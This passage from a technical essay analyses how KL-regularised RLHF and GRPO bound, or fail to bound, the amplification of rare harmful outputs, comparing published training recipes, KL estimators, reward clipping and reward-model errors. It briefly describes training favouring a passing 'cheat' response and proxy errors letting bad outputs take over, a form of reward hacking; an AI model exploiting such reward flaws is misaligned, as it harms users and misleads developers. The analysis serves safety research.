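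Light tails aren't enough to bound the density ratio when the sigmoid is applied to the average reward. Near the optimum, the sigmoid acts like a straight line with the same slope as the sigmoid at that point. The resulting policy is therefore the tilt for the raw reward with a larger β, and its density ratio still has no maximum when the reward is Gaussian.

### Published settings

Meta's developers started with a bounded reward score for their Llama 2 chat models, then removed the bound. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. The developers used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise, so the combined score also stayed between 0 and 1. They then applied the logit function, which undoes the sigmoid and makes the range infinite, and whitened the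 result. They did this to improve stability and balance the reward properly against the KL penalty.

Keeping the sigmoid would not have given a useful bound, because with R = 1 and the paper's values of β, R/β would have been 100 for the two smaller models and 200 for the two larger ones.

The table applies the test to published settings, with p set to one in a million. The last column gives the smallest β that would pass with the same reward.

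| Recipe | Reward | R | β | R/β | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Centred score | no limit | 0.02 | no limit | none is enough |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Whitened logit | no limit | 0.01 | no limit | none is enough |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | Whitened logit | no limit | 0.005 | no limit | none is enough |
| *Secrets of RLHF* | Z-score clipped at ±0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.043 |
| *N+ Implementation Details*, 1B reward model | Centred score | 13.7 (observed) | 0.05 | 275 | 1.0 |
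| *N+ Implementation Details*, 6.9B reward model | Centred score | 14.8 (observed) | 0.05 | 295 | 1.1 |
| *VinePPO* | Correct or not | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.072 |
| Fu and colleagues | Centred sigmoid | 1 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.072 |
| verl, penalty switched on | Correct or not | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| DeepSeek-R1 settings in TRL | Accuracy plus format | 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.14 |

The DeepSeek-R1 row uses the configuration that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives for reproducing the model. Its algorithm, GRPO, also rescales rewards within each prompt's group of samples, which changes the effective β. The verl row assumes a pass/fail reward. verl leaves the KL penalty out of the reward by default, and some newer configurations in TRL's documentation, such as the one for DAPO, set β to zero, so no reward range can pass the test. OpenRLHF has no single row because users can supply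 any reward function and turn on normalization separately.

Most of the recipes with a finite range far exceed the limit on R/β. A reward between 0 and 1 with β = 0.005 exceeds it by a factor of 14 and has a range cap of exp(200), or about 7 × 10^86. *VinePPO* exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 700. It searched values of β from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and chose the smallest, although 0.1 would have met the limit.

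*Secrets of RLHF* is the only paper in the table that passes, and its pass is doubtful. The clipping threshold of 0.3 and the KL weight of 0.05 come from separate experiments, the normalization statistics change with the policy, and the paper recommends looser clipping. A threshold of 1 would give R/β = 40. Even with frozen statistics and the values in the table, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm could rise to 14%. The paper also mentions that Anthropic had used a KL weight of 0.001. At that weight, the reward would have to stay within a range of 0.014 to pass.

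Training can produce outputs that score outside the observed ranges for the summarization models, so those ranges are not limits. They also pool many prompts, and the range on a single prompt is probably smaller, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion. The 1B reward model's scores have an overall standard deviation of 1.7. If the standard deviation within a prompt were only a third of that, s/β would still be 11, and the Gaussian calculation in the second section showed no protection at s/β = 10.

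Suppose Llama 2's whitened scores for responses to a single prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Keeping the probability of a harmful output below 1% after training, if it starts at one in a million, would then require a β of about 0.2, which is 20 to 40 times the values Meta used.

Pass/fail rewards give a tighter bound than the table suggests. At such small values of β, their cap is almost exactly 1/q, where q is π0's pass rate on the prompt. For the DeepSeek-R1 settings, q is the share of responses that are both correct and properly formatted. The range test matters on problems that π0 almost never solves, where 1/q is also very large.

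### What it would take to pass

With a reward between 0 and 1, β must be at least 0.072 to pass the basic test and at least 0.22 to keep a one-in-a-million harm below one in 10,000. With the centred sigmoid, these minimums are halved if the developer averages over all of π0's responses, because the sigmoid's mean cap is exp(1/(2β)). Fu and colleagues would then have to raise β from 0.005 to 0.036 to pass the basic test.

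At β = 0.005, scaling the reward down to a range of 0.07 has the same effect as raising β to 0.072. Clipping it to that range instead keeps the strong pressure against scores just below the ceiling but gives all scores above it the same reward. If a known share of π0's responses reach the ceiling, the mass cap makes the range irrelevant, and β can stay as it is.

A small R/β leaves room for substantial training. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the upper limit B on the reward as a setting that controls how far the policy can move, and ask which reward between 0 and B serves the user best. They prove that the best reward gives B to responses whose quality is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold for each prompt is the average quality of the resulting policy's responses.

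In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral answer 1 point more. With β = 1, training on the user's own values raises the neutral answer's probability to 23%, while training on a two-level reward with B = 3 raises it to 69%. R/β is then 3, so the probability of a one-in-a-million harmful output could rise to at most about 20 in a million.

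With R/β at 4.6, a two-level reward can raise the best tenth of π0's responses from 10% to 92% of the output while keeping that harm below one in 10,000. But if only one response in a thousand is good enough, the same setting raises the share of good responses to about 9%.

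## Does the trained model obey the bound?

The caps so far apply to π*, the exact optimum of the training objective. Real training only approaches π*, and popular training code often optimizes a different objective. Small deviations from π* that hardly affect average performance can greatly affect rare harms.

### How much harm a small shortfall allows

By the identity in the first section, any policy's objective value is β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The optimum itself reaches β·log Z. If a trained policy falls short of that by δ, then

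KL(π ‖ π*) = δ/β.

Under π*, the probability of harm is at most C·p. For the trained policy we know only its KL divergence from π*, so we have to use the logarithmic bound from the first section, with π* in place of π0. If h is the probability of harm after training,

h ≤ (δ/β + ln 2) / ln(1/(C·p)).

Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, β = 0.05, the cap is 100 and the base harm rate is one in a million. The optimal policy then produces harm in at most one in 10,000 responses. For a policy that is not optimal, solving the two-class inequality numerically gives the following limits.

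| Shortfall δ | KL(π ‖ π*) | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.00007 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 15.5% |

A policy that falls 0.005 short of the optimum would look very well trained, yet it could produce more than 200 times as much harm as the optimal policy. To guarantee even a 0.1% limit on harm, the developer would have to know that the policy is within 0.00007 of the best possible value. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating their average that precisely takes about two million samples.

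The objective doesn't push training towards these worst cases, but it does little to prevent them. A one-in-a-million response turns up about once in 2,000 batches of 512, so training almost never corrects its probability directly. Its probability after training depends mostly on how the network generalizes from other responses, which the bound doesn't cover.

A network that can't represent π* may break the cap even if training works perfectly. Dymetman shows that the best policy within a restricted family is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), and compares candidates in a toy problem where three of five outputs pass a test. The original model passes half of the time, so the mass cap is 2. One candidate passes 93% of the time and makes no output more than 1.9 times as likely as before. Another passes 98% of the time but breaks the cap by making one output 4.9 times as likely. By my calculation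 from these probabilities, the second candidate scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

### GRPO removes the reward range

Many recent reasoning models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of G responses to a prompt, often 16.
2. A checker or reward model gives them scores r1 to rG.
3. The code replaces each score with A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), using the group's own mean and standard deviation.
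4. An update raises the probability of responses with a positive A and lowers that of the others, while a KL term pulls the model back towards π0.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026), a November paper on training with automatically checked answers, still uses this formula but adds a small constant to the standard deviation.

Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number leaves A unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in its denominator. Scaling the reward down therefore has almost no effect in GRPO, although it shrinks the cap in the standard objective.

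The normalized scores do have a limit of √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for a group of 16. If one response scores d above the group mean, the other G − 1 deviations must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(G − 1). Adding d² for the response itself and dividing by G gives a group variance of at least d²/(G − 1), so A is at most √(G − 1). A response reaches this limit if it passes and the rest of its group fails.

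This limits the size of each update, but not the total change over many updates. A response that keeps scoring above its group's average keeps gaining probability until the KL penalty offsets the gain. If the penalty is the exact KL, the density ratio at that point is at most exp(2√(G − 1)/β), which is about 10^84 for G = 16 and β = 0.04.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO leads when rewards are pass/fail, groups are very large and the KL penalty is exact. Each ideal update produces an exponential tilt of π0, but with β replaced by

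β·√(v(1 − v)),

where v is the pass rate of the previous policy. The effective β is half the nominal one at a pass rate of 50%, and about a tenth of it at 1% or 99%.

With β = 1, on a prompt that π0 passes 10% of the time, the ordinary tilt raises the pass rate to 23%. Under GRPO's ideal updates, the pass rate goes to 76%, then 53%, and settles near 45%. On a prompt that π0 passes once in a million attempts, the ordinary tilt raises the rate to 2.7 in a million, while GRPO's first ideal update makes passing almost certain. GRPO therefore exceeds the range cap of exp(1/β). The mass cap still holds, because each ideal policy is still a tilt of π0 by a pass/fail reward, but on the second prompt it allows amplification by a factor of up to a million.

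In practice, a group of 16 will almost never contain such a rare pass. Without one, all the scores in the group are equal, and the model learns nothing from them. Mroueh also trained a small model on school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Its average pass rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but hardly changed on prompts that the original model never solved. Pass rates moved towards the predicted values but stopped short of them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

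Mroueh proves that the pass rate stays close to the predicted value if these errors are small in total variation, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. This guarantee doesn't help much with rare harms, since a total variation of 1% allows harmful responses to become more frequent by one percentage point.

Groups of two show what goes wrong with a moving comparison. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out, the better response then gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever their raw scores. The expected score is therefore a rank, 2F − 1, where F is the share of the current policy's responses that score lower. If the code measured F against π0, this would be a quantile reward with a cap of about 2/β, or 20 at β = 0.1. But F is uniform under the current policy instead. With an exact KL penalty and continuous scores,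 the density ratio at the point where training settles is proportional to exp(2F/β), and requiring π0's probabilities to sum to 1 gives a largest ratio of

(β/2)·(exp(2/β) − 1),

which is about 24 million at β = 0.1.

### The KL penalty that the code applies

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so training code estimates it from the model's own samples. The simplest estimate is the log ratio log(π(y)/π0(y)). A popular alternative, called k3, adds π0(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log ratio, which keeps the average the same and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

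*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a KL estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each sample and which samples the model produces. Code that puts the estimate into the loss and differentiates it captures only the first effect. For the plain log ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't hold the policy near π0, whatever the value of β.

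For k3, the extra term supplies a gradient, but it is the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(π0 ‖ π). That divergence is an average over responses from π0, so it mainly penalizes the policy for making common responses much less likely. Suppose training raises a one-in-a-million response to 50% and halves the probability of everything else. The ordinary KL is 6.2 and the reversed KL is 0.69. If the response started at one in a trillion, the ordinary KL would be 13.1 and the reversed KL would still be 0.69.

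With the reversed penalty, the optimal density ratio is β/(λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tang and Munos confirm in small simulations that training with k3 in the loss converges to this policy rather than to the exponential tilt. Since r is never more than R below its maximum, λ must exceed the top score by at least β − R. If R is below β, the density ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − R/β). If R is above β, bounding the range does not cap the ratio. For example, if one very rare response has the top score and all others have the bottom score, the trained policy gives the rare response a probability of at least 1 − β/R. At R/β = 4.6, where the exponential tilt can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 100, this probability is at least 78%, however rare the response was before training.

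The mass cap still holds at this optimum. All responses at the ceiling have the same density ratio, and if they make up a share q of π0's responses, that ratio can't exceed 1/q.

GRPO combines k3 in the loss with group normalization. Vojnovic and Yun find that a policy which further updates leave unchanged has a density ratio of

1 / (1 − (A(y) − average A)/β),

where A(y) is the expected normalized score of the response. This isn't an exponential tilt either. With two possible answers and very large groups, the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rarely π0 gives it and however small its lead. At β = 0.5, that is 80%. The ordinary tilt would raise a one-in-a-million answer with a 1-point lead to just 7.4 in a million. At β = 0.04, which they give as the default in the TRL library, GRPO's minimum is 99.8%.

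These formulas treat a response as a single choice, but language models write token by token. Tang and Munos show that a loss summed over tokens leaves out each token's effect on the KL of later tokens. With k3, the gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses, so even the formula above is only an approximation for real models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reweights k3 by the ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. This removes the bias in the gradient of each token's KL, but doesn't account for the token's effect on later ones.

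Using the correct penalty doesn't seem to reduce performance. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in standard RLHF, gives the correct gradient if the samples come from the current policy. This version trained stably and outperformed k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the 7B model's average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Putting the log ratio in the loss often made training unstable, and putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. They measured accuracy but not how large the density ratios became.

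### Clipped and missing penalties

Some code clips the log ratio to between −τ and τ before applying the penalty, because extreme values destabilize training. This caps the penalty for any response at β·τ, which is 0.5 when β = 0.05 and τ = 10. Suppose a harmful response has a score of 1 and a base rate of one in a trillion, while all other responses score 0.4. The exponential tilt would produce the harmful response about once in 6 million attempts. Under the clipped penalty, a policy that always gives that response gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for π0. The optimal policy gives it about 95% of the time and does slightly better than 0.5.

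Clipping leaves the tilt as the optimum if the threshold τ is high enough that R is at most β·(τ − 1). No response then gains enough probability to make exceeding the threshold worthwhile.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the clipped penalty for a different purpose, to bound the gap between measured and true performance. They prove that clipping adds an error that more data can't remove, and recommend a threshold that balances it against sampling noise. With 1,000 prompts, 16 responses to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips the most extreme 12% of log ratios. Clipping this many may suit estimates of average performance, but the responses with the most extreme log ratios are where the penalty matters most for rare harms.

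Other recipes have no KL penalty. For example, *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets the KL coefficient to zero. As Dymetman notes, if the reward is pass/fail, every policy that always passes is then optimal, including one that repeats a single passing response. If that response is a cheat, the objective does not favour an honest solution over it, so even the mass cap no longer applies.

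*DeepTool* describes clipping the policy ratio as a guard against moving too far from the reference policy. In standard GRPO, this ratio compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest samples, so clipping restrains each update rather than the total movement away from the reference policy. With a clipping range of 20%, a token could still become a million times as likely after 76 updates in the same direction.

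The table lists what remains at the exact optimum for each penalty. It assumes a fixed reward and treats a response as a single choice. The range caps no longer apply under GRPO's normalization.

| KL term | Range cap | Mass cap (1/q) |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, subtracted from the reward | exp(R/β) | holds |
| Log ratio, in the loss | none | none |
| k3, in the loss | 1/(1 − R/β) if R < β, otherwise none | holds |
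| Clipped log ratio, subtracted from the reward | exp(R/β) if R ≤ β·(τ − 1) | holds if 1/q ≤ exp(τ − 1) |
| No KL term | none | none |

### Resetting the reference

Even a correct penalty limits amplification only relative to the reference policy it uses. If a developer makes each round's optimum the reference for the next, N rounds with a fixed reward are equivalent to one round at β/N, as noted in the fourth section. The range cap relative to the original reference therefore grows from exp(R/β) to exp(N·R/β).

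*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. At that coefficient, the range cap was vacuous even before the first reset. But resets would also defeat a carefully chosen β. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.22, the cap is about 100 after one round, about 10,000 after two, and almost a million after three. A round of 400 steps probably ends well before the optimum, so actual amplification may grow much more slowly.

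The mass cap doesn't grow if the reward and its ceiling stay fixed, because the combined result is still a single tilt of π0. But training errors carry over between rounds. If an error in one round raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand, the next round's KL penalty is measured from one in a thousand.

### Sampling from the optimum without training

A developer can avoid training error by using rejection sampling to sample directly from the tilted distribution π*. The original model π0 proposes a response y, and the system accepts it with probability exp(−g(y)/β), where g(y) is how far the reward of y falls below the highest possible reward. If the system rejects y, it draws another response. The probability of returning y is therefore proportional to π0(y)·exp(−g(y)/β), so the returned responses follow π* exactly.

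The average acceptance rate is E0[exp(−g/β)], or 1/C, so the method needs C proposals per accepted response on average. That is 20 proposals for a quantile reward at β = 0.05 and 87 for the Gaussian example clipped at the 99th percentile. The reward must have an upper bound, because g is calculated from the reward's highest value.

The developer can also stop after N proposals and return the last one if the system accepts none. As with best-of-N, no response then becomes more than N times as likely, even if the reward model's scores are badly wrong. With N = 5C, the system reaches this limit without accepting a proposal less than 1% of the time.

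Rejection sampling takes extra compute for every answer, whereas training takes it only once. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling on a different distribution to choose clinical notes for experts to label. When this would need too many proposals, the paper suggests fine-tuning a model against a modified reward instead, but that brings back the error from training.

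### Checking a trained model

Testing only the original model's outputs can miss the responses that training will amplify. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove this in a simple model where experts label sampled outputs and correct only those outputs' scores. Suppose 1,000 different bad outputs share a total base rate of 0.1%, and the reward model scores each of them 14β above the good output. Their theorem implies, with 95% confidence, that even after 1.8 million labels on samples from the original model π0, the optimal model for the corrected reward still produces bad outputs at least 93% of the time. About 20,000 labels are enough if the samples come from a distribution designed to cover the outputs that training could amplify. This example is pessimistic because real reward models would generalize from one corrected output to similar ones.

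After training, a developer can try to measure the shortfall δ. This requires β·log Z, which is very hard to estimate for raw Gaussian rewards but known for quantile rewards. For quantile rewards at β = 0.05, β·log Z is 0.850. If the trained policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is 0.840, the shortfall is 0.010, and dividing by β gives a KL from the optimum of about 0.2. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability under π0, the optimum would produce it at most 20 times in a million, but this policy could produce it up to 3.2% of the time. For other rewards with a ceiling, the developer can estimate Z from n samples of π0 with a relative standard error of at most √(C/n), where C is the cap on amplification. With a cap of 100 and 10,000 samples, the error is at most 10%.

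Measuring density ratios gives a stronger check. The developer samples responses from the trained model, adds up each response's token log-probabilities under both models, and subtracts. At the exact optimum, no difference exceeds log C. If none of n samples exceeds it, then with 95% confidence the responses above the cap have a total probability below about 3/n. Splitting the harmful responses into those below and above the cap gives

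h ≤ C·p + 3/n.

With C = 100, p of one in a million and 10,000 samples, this limits harm to 0.04%, compared with 3.2% in the previous example. The limit applies to every kind of harm at once, and nobody has to recognize a harmful response to run the check.

The term 3/n is also the check's main weakness. If the base rate is one in a trillion, C·p is one in ten billion, but 10,000 samples can't rule out harm in 0.03% of responses. Confirming a rate of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion samples. The result also holds only for the prompt and sampling settings the developer tested. Sampling over many prompts bounds the average harm across them, but an attacker can evade that bound by choosing an unusual prompt.

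## What does a bounded reward stop telling apart?

Even when training stays within a cap, the cap keeps the model from concentrating on the very best responses. A reward that flattens at high scores also erases the differences among them. How much this matters depends largely on whether the reward model ranked those responses correctly.

### The price of a cap

The quantilizer from the third section has the highest average proxy reward possible under a density-ratio cap of 1/q. If the scores are Gaussian under π0, its average score is φ(z)/q standard deviations above π0's average, where φ is the normal density and z is the normal quantile of 1 − q. When the reward model judges the comparisons, the quantilizer's responses beat π0's with probability 1 − q/2.

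| Cap | Average score (standard deviations) | Gain over the previous row | Win rate over π0 | Most harm if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 95% | 10 in a million |
| 100 | 2.67 | 0.91 | 99.5% | 100 in a million |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.70 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 99.995% | 1% |

Each row allows ten times as much harm as the row before, for a smaller gain in reward. The gain in true quality is smaller still. If quality and proxy are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 improves quality by about 0.36 standard deviations. A cap of 10 or 100 therefore seems to sacrifice little quality in ordinary chat. It sacrifices much more on hard problems, where the only useful responses may be rarer than one in 10,000.

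### Distinctions that disappear

Under a hard ceiling, a superb response earns the same reward as one that barely reaches the ceiling, so the reward doesn't push training toward the better one. Such ties can also slow learning by reducing the variance of the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance hampers RLHF however accurate the reward model is. For a reward with two levels that are R apart, the variance is R²·v(1−v), where v is the share of the model's responses at the upper level. When v rises from 50% to 99%, the variance falls by a factor of about 25, so the training signal weakens as the model improves.

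Quantile rewards keep the order of the responses but discard the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on an easy prompt and 3 on a difficult one. With the raw reward and β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.005 on the easy prompt and 4.5 on the difficult one. With quantile rewards at β = 0.05, the divergence is about 2 on both. On the easy prompt, quantile rewards raise the average score by only about 0.2 points, so raters would prefer the new responses about 55% of the time. That gain is too small to justify the risk, because a rare harm can still become 20 times as likely.

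Transformations also change the trade-offs between goals, sometimes for the better. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid, compare a balanced response that beats the reference for each of two goals 90% of the time with a lopsided one that beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the tilt weights them equally. With the sum of log-sigmoids, the balanced response gets 1.8 times the weight of the lopsided one at β = 1, and about 400 times at β = 0.1.

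A reward that flattens at the bottom can favour a dangerous response over a mediocre one. Suppose the dangerous response beats the helpfulness reference 99% of the time and the harmlessness reference 0.1% of the time, while the mediocre response beats them 50% and 45% of the time. The sum of two centred sigmoids is 0.991 for the dangerous response and 0.95 for the mediocre one, so training favours the dangerous one. The log-sigmoid has no floor, and at β = 1 it favours the mediocre response by a factor of 227.

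### Are the top scores worth keeping?

The log-sigmoid gives nearly the same score to the two responses from the fourth section, which beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, whereas the raw reward separates them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between such responses, and doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart.

The doubt about the reward model seems justified. Raters would have to compare the weaker response with the reference about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it lose even once. The claim about people is harder to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, which the transformation is based on. Under that model, a rater comparing the two responses directly would choose the better one 91% of the time. The preference might still be mild, since people can consistently choose one option even when the difference matters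 little to them.

Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference score, σ(r − r_ref), with win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the preference score reached about 0.8, a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference reward, and then the relationship weakened. The reward model may be better calibrated on ordinary responses, because the responses tested came from models trained to score highly, and selecting on any noisy score inflates it.

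The finding supports capping the reward more than it supports the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues recommend, because the sigmoid still rises by 0.2 above the point where calibration worsens. At their β of 0.005, the optimal KL-regularized policy would upweight a response at the top of that range exp(40) times as much as one at the bottom.

The amount of preference data also limits what high scores can mean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models the true rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s. In this model, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

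s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + N)}),

where K is the policy's KL divergence and N is the expected number of responses in the comparison data that could answer the prompt. A quantilizer with cap C has a KL of log C, so raising its cap beyond 1 + N does not raise this limit. With 300 comparisons on a prompt, each between two new responses, N is 600 if data from other prompts don't help. Real reward models can do better than this, because they generalize between similar responses and the proof treats all responses as unrelated.

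Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, agree that errors among high scores do the most damage, but they try to correct those errors instead of flattening the scores. In their analysis, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 under π0, and the proxy assigns the same set of scores in a possibly different order. If g(u) is the true quality of a response with proxy score u, the optimum has an average quality of

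∫ g(u)·exp(u/β) du / (β·(exp(1/β) − 1)),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This average is also the true win rate over π0. The exponential puts most of the weight on the top scores when β is small. The table applies the formula to three proxies and adds a ceiling at the median.

| Proxy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 66% | 95% | 98% |
| Top half in reverse order | 60% | 55% | 52% |
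| All but the top tenth in reverse order | 45% | 84% | 97% |
| Top half tied by a ceiling | 57% | 72% | 74% |

If the reward model ranks the top half of responses in reverse order, stronger optimization makes the trained model worse, and a ceiling on the reward raises the win rate from 52% to 74% at β = 0.02. If the ranking is correct, the same ceiling lowers the win rate from 98% to 74%. So a developer has to know how accurately the reward model ranks high-scoring responses, and average accuracy over all pairs doesn't measure that.

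Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, which are weighted checklists written for each prompt, to improve that accuracy. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, from 0 to 1. Good and excellent responses can easily tie. GPT-4.1 therefore compares the two highest-scoring responses in a pool from stronger models and adds criteria on which they differ. In a medical example, two answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

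With four such refinements, the rubrics' agreement with the final judge on pairs of strong responses rose from 40.3% to 49.2%, counting ties as errors. On weaker pairs it rose from 66.2% to 68.9%. A model trained on medical questions with the most varied refinements won 34.4% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. Refinement can therefore recover some of the distinctions between strong responses, but even the refined rubrics ordered fewer than half of the strong pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rubrics match human preferences.

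### The best bounded reward has two levels

When a user's true utility is known, the best bounded reward discards more detail than a ceiling does. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that this optimal reward is the two-level one from the fifth section, which equals B above a threshold and 0 below it.

A short calculation shows why. Raising the reward of one response slightly takes probability from all the others in proportion. The user's average utility then changes at the rate

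π(y)·(u(y) − U)/β,

where u(y) is the utility of that response and U is the policy's average. The rate is positive for every response better than the average and negative for every response worse than it, so each reward should go to one of its two limits.

In the paper's example, a slanted answer has a utility of 1 and a neutral answer has a utility of 2. Training on these utilities directly gives the user an average utility of 1.23, while training on the two-level reward gives 1.69.

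The reward needs only two levels, but choosing the threshold requires knowing how strong the user's preferences are. Suppose π0 gives a bad answer (utility 0) 50% of the time, a good one (utility 1) 49% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and exp(B/β) = 100. If the excellent answer has a utility of 10, only that answer should get the top reward, and its probability rises to 50%. If the excellent answer has a utility of 1.2, the good answer should get the top reward too. The ranking of the answers is the same in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine the threshold.

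With a faulty proxy, the threshold has a serious weakness. A harmful response that scores just above it gets the same reward as the best response, whereas the raw reward might have raised its probability only slightly. Suppose the proxy places a share h of harmful responses and a share g of harmless ones above the threshold, and write k for exp(B/β). Training multiplies the odds of harm by

(1 + h(k−1)) / (1 + g(k−1)).

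With k = 100 and g = 10%, the odds nearly double if h is 20% and fall by almost half if h is 5%. The factor never exceeds k, so the range cap holds, but the theorem no longer implies that this is the best reward for the user.

In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid, because a small error near the threshold could otherwise flip the reward. They tested the sigmoid on methods that use a reward model to steer π0's choice of tokens without training π0. In one method, a plain ceiling lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above π0's 2.95, while the sigmoid raised it to 3.37. In another, the average score was 3.26 with the uncapped reward, 3.29 with the ceiling and 3.40 with the sigmoid.

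The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results, so these numbers measure lost proxy reward, which may not mean lower quality. Separately, GPT-4 rated the soft threshold's responses at least as good as the alternatives' about two thirds of the time. That share includes ties, so the support is modest.

### Strength of preference that comparisons miss

Comparisons carry little information about how much each person cares, so a raw reward fitted to them has little of that information for bounding to remove. Suppose nine users in ten get 0.05 more utility from response A than from response B, while the tenth gets 1 more from B. B is better on average, because its advantage averages 0.1 across all users and A's averages 0.045. Each user chooses A over B with probability σ(κ·gap), where the gap is A's utility minus B's for that user and κ measures how reliably choices follow utility.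 At κ = 10, A wins 56% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them gives A the higher reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by the distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

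(κ/2)·(1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5.0 at κ = 10. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a larger κ makes choices follow each user's own ranking more reliably. In the limit of large κ, the choices no longer reveal how strongly anyone holds a preference.

RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with κ when a KL constraint keeps the policy near π0. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with clipped rewards and traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those that π0 produces. In a representative case, the distortion grows like κ·L up to logarithmic factors, where L is an upper limit on the log ratio between the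 two distributions. If some response is 1,000 times as common in one distribution as in the other, L is at least 6.9. If raters compare π0's own responses, the distortion grows only in proportion to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant.

Clipping can therefore achieve nearly optimal average utility, at least in theory. The result doesn't identify a good ceiling for a particular reward model, because it leaves out constant factors. It also concerns average utility, not rare harms.

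Information about users can partly make up for what comparisons leave out. Brodkey and colleagues trained a policy that adapts to overlapping groups of users, with one simulated comparison per person. On human ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treats all users alike.

### Rare mistakes within the bounds

Even a narrow reward range leaves room for disastrous errors about rare outputs. In the last section's model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, let ε be the total probability of bad outputs under π0, and let the judge score each of them γ above the good output. After ideal training, the probability of a bad output is

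ε·exp(γ/β) / (1 − ε + ε·exp(γ/β)).

With ε = 0.1% and γ = 0.5, the whole reward range is only 0.5, but bad outputs still take over as β shrinks.

| β | Bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

Testing the judge on π0's outputs would hardly reveal the problem, because the judge's average error on those outputs is only 0.0015 if the true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones.

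Capping the reward at the 99th percentile of π0's scores would keep bad outputs from taking over, even if no one found the judge's mistake. Good outputs score exactly at that percentile, so the cap gives good and bad outputs the same reward, and the bad ones stay at 0.1%. If the judge were corrected, training on the true reward at β = 0.05 would instead reduce bad outputs to about two in a trillion.

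### Labelling the outputs that training could amplify

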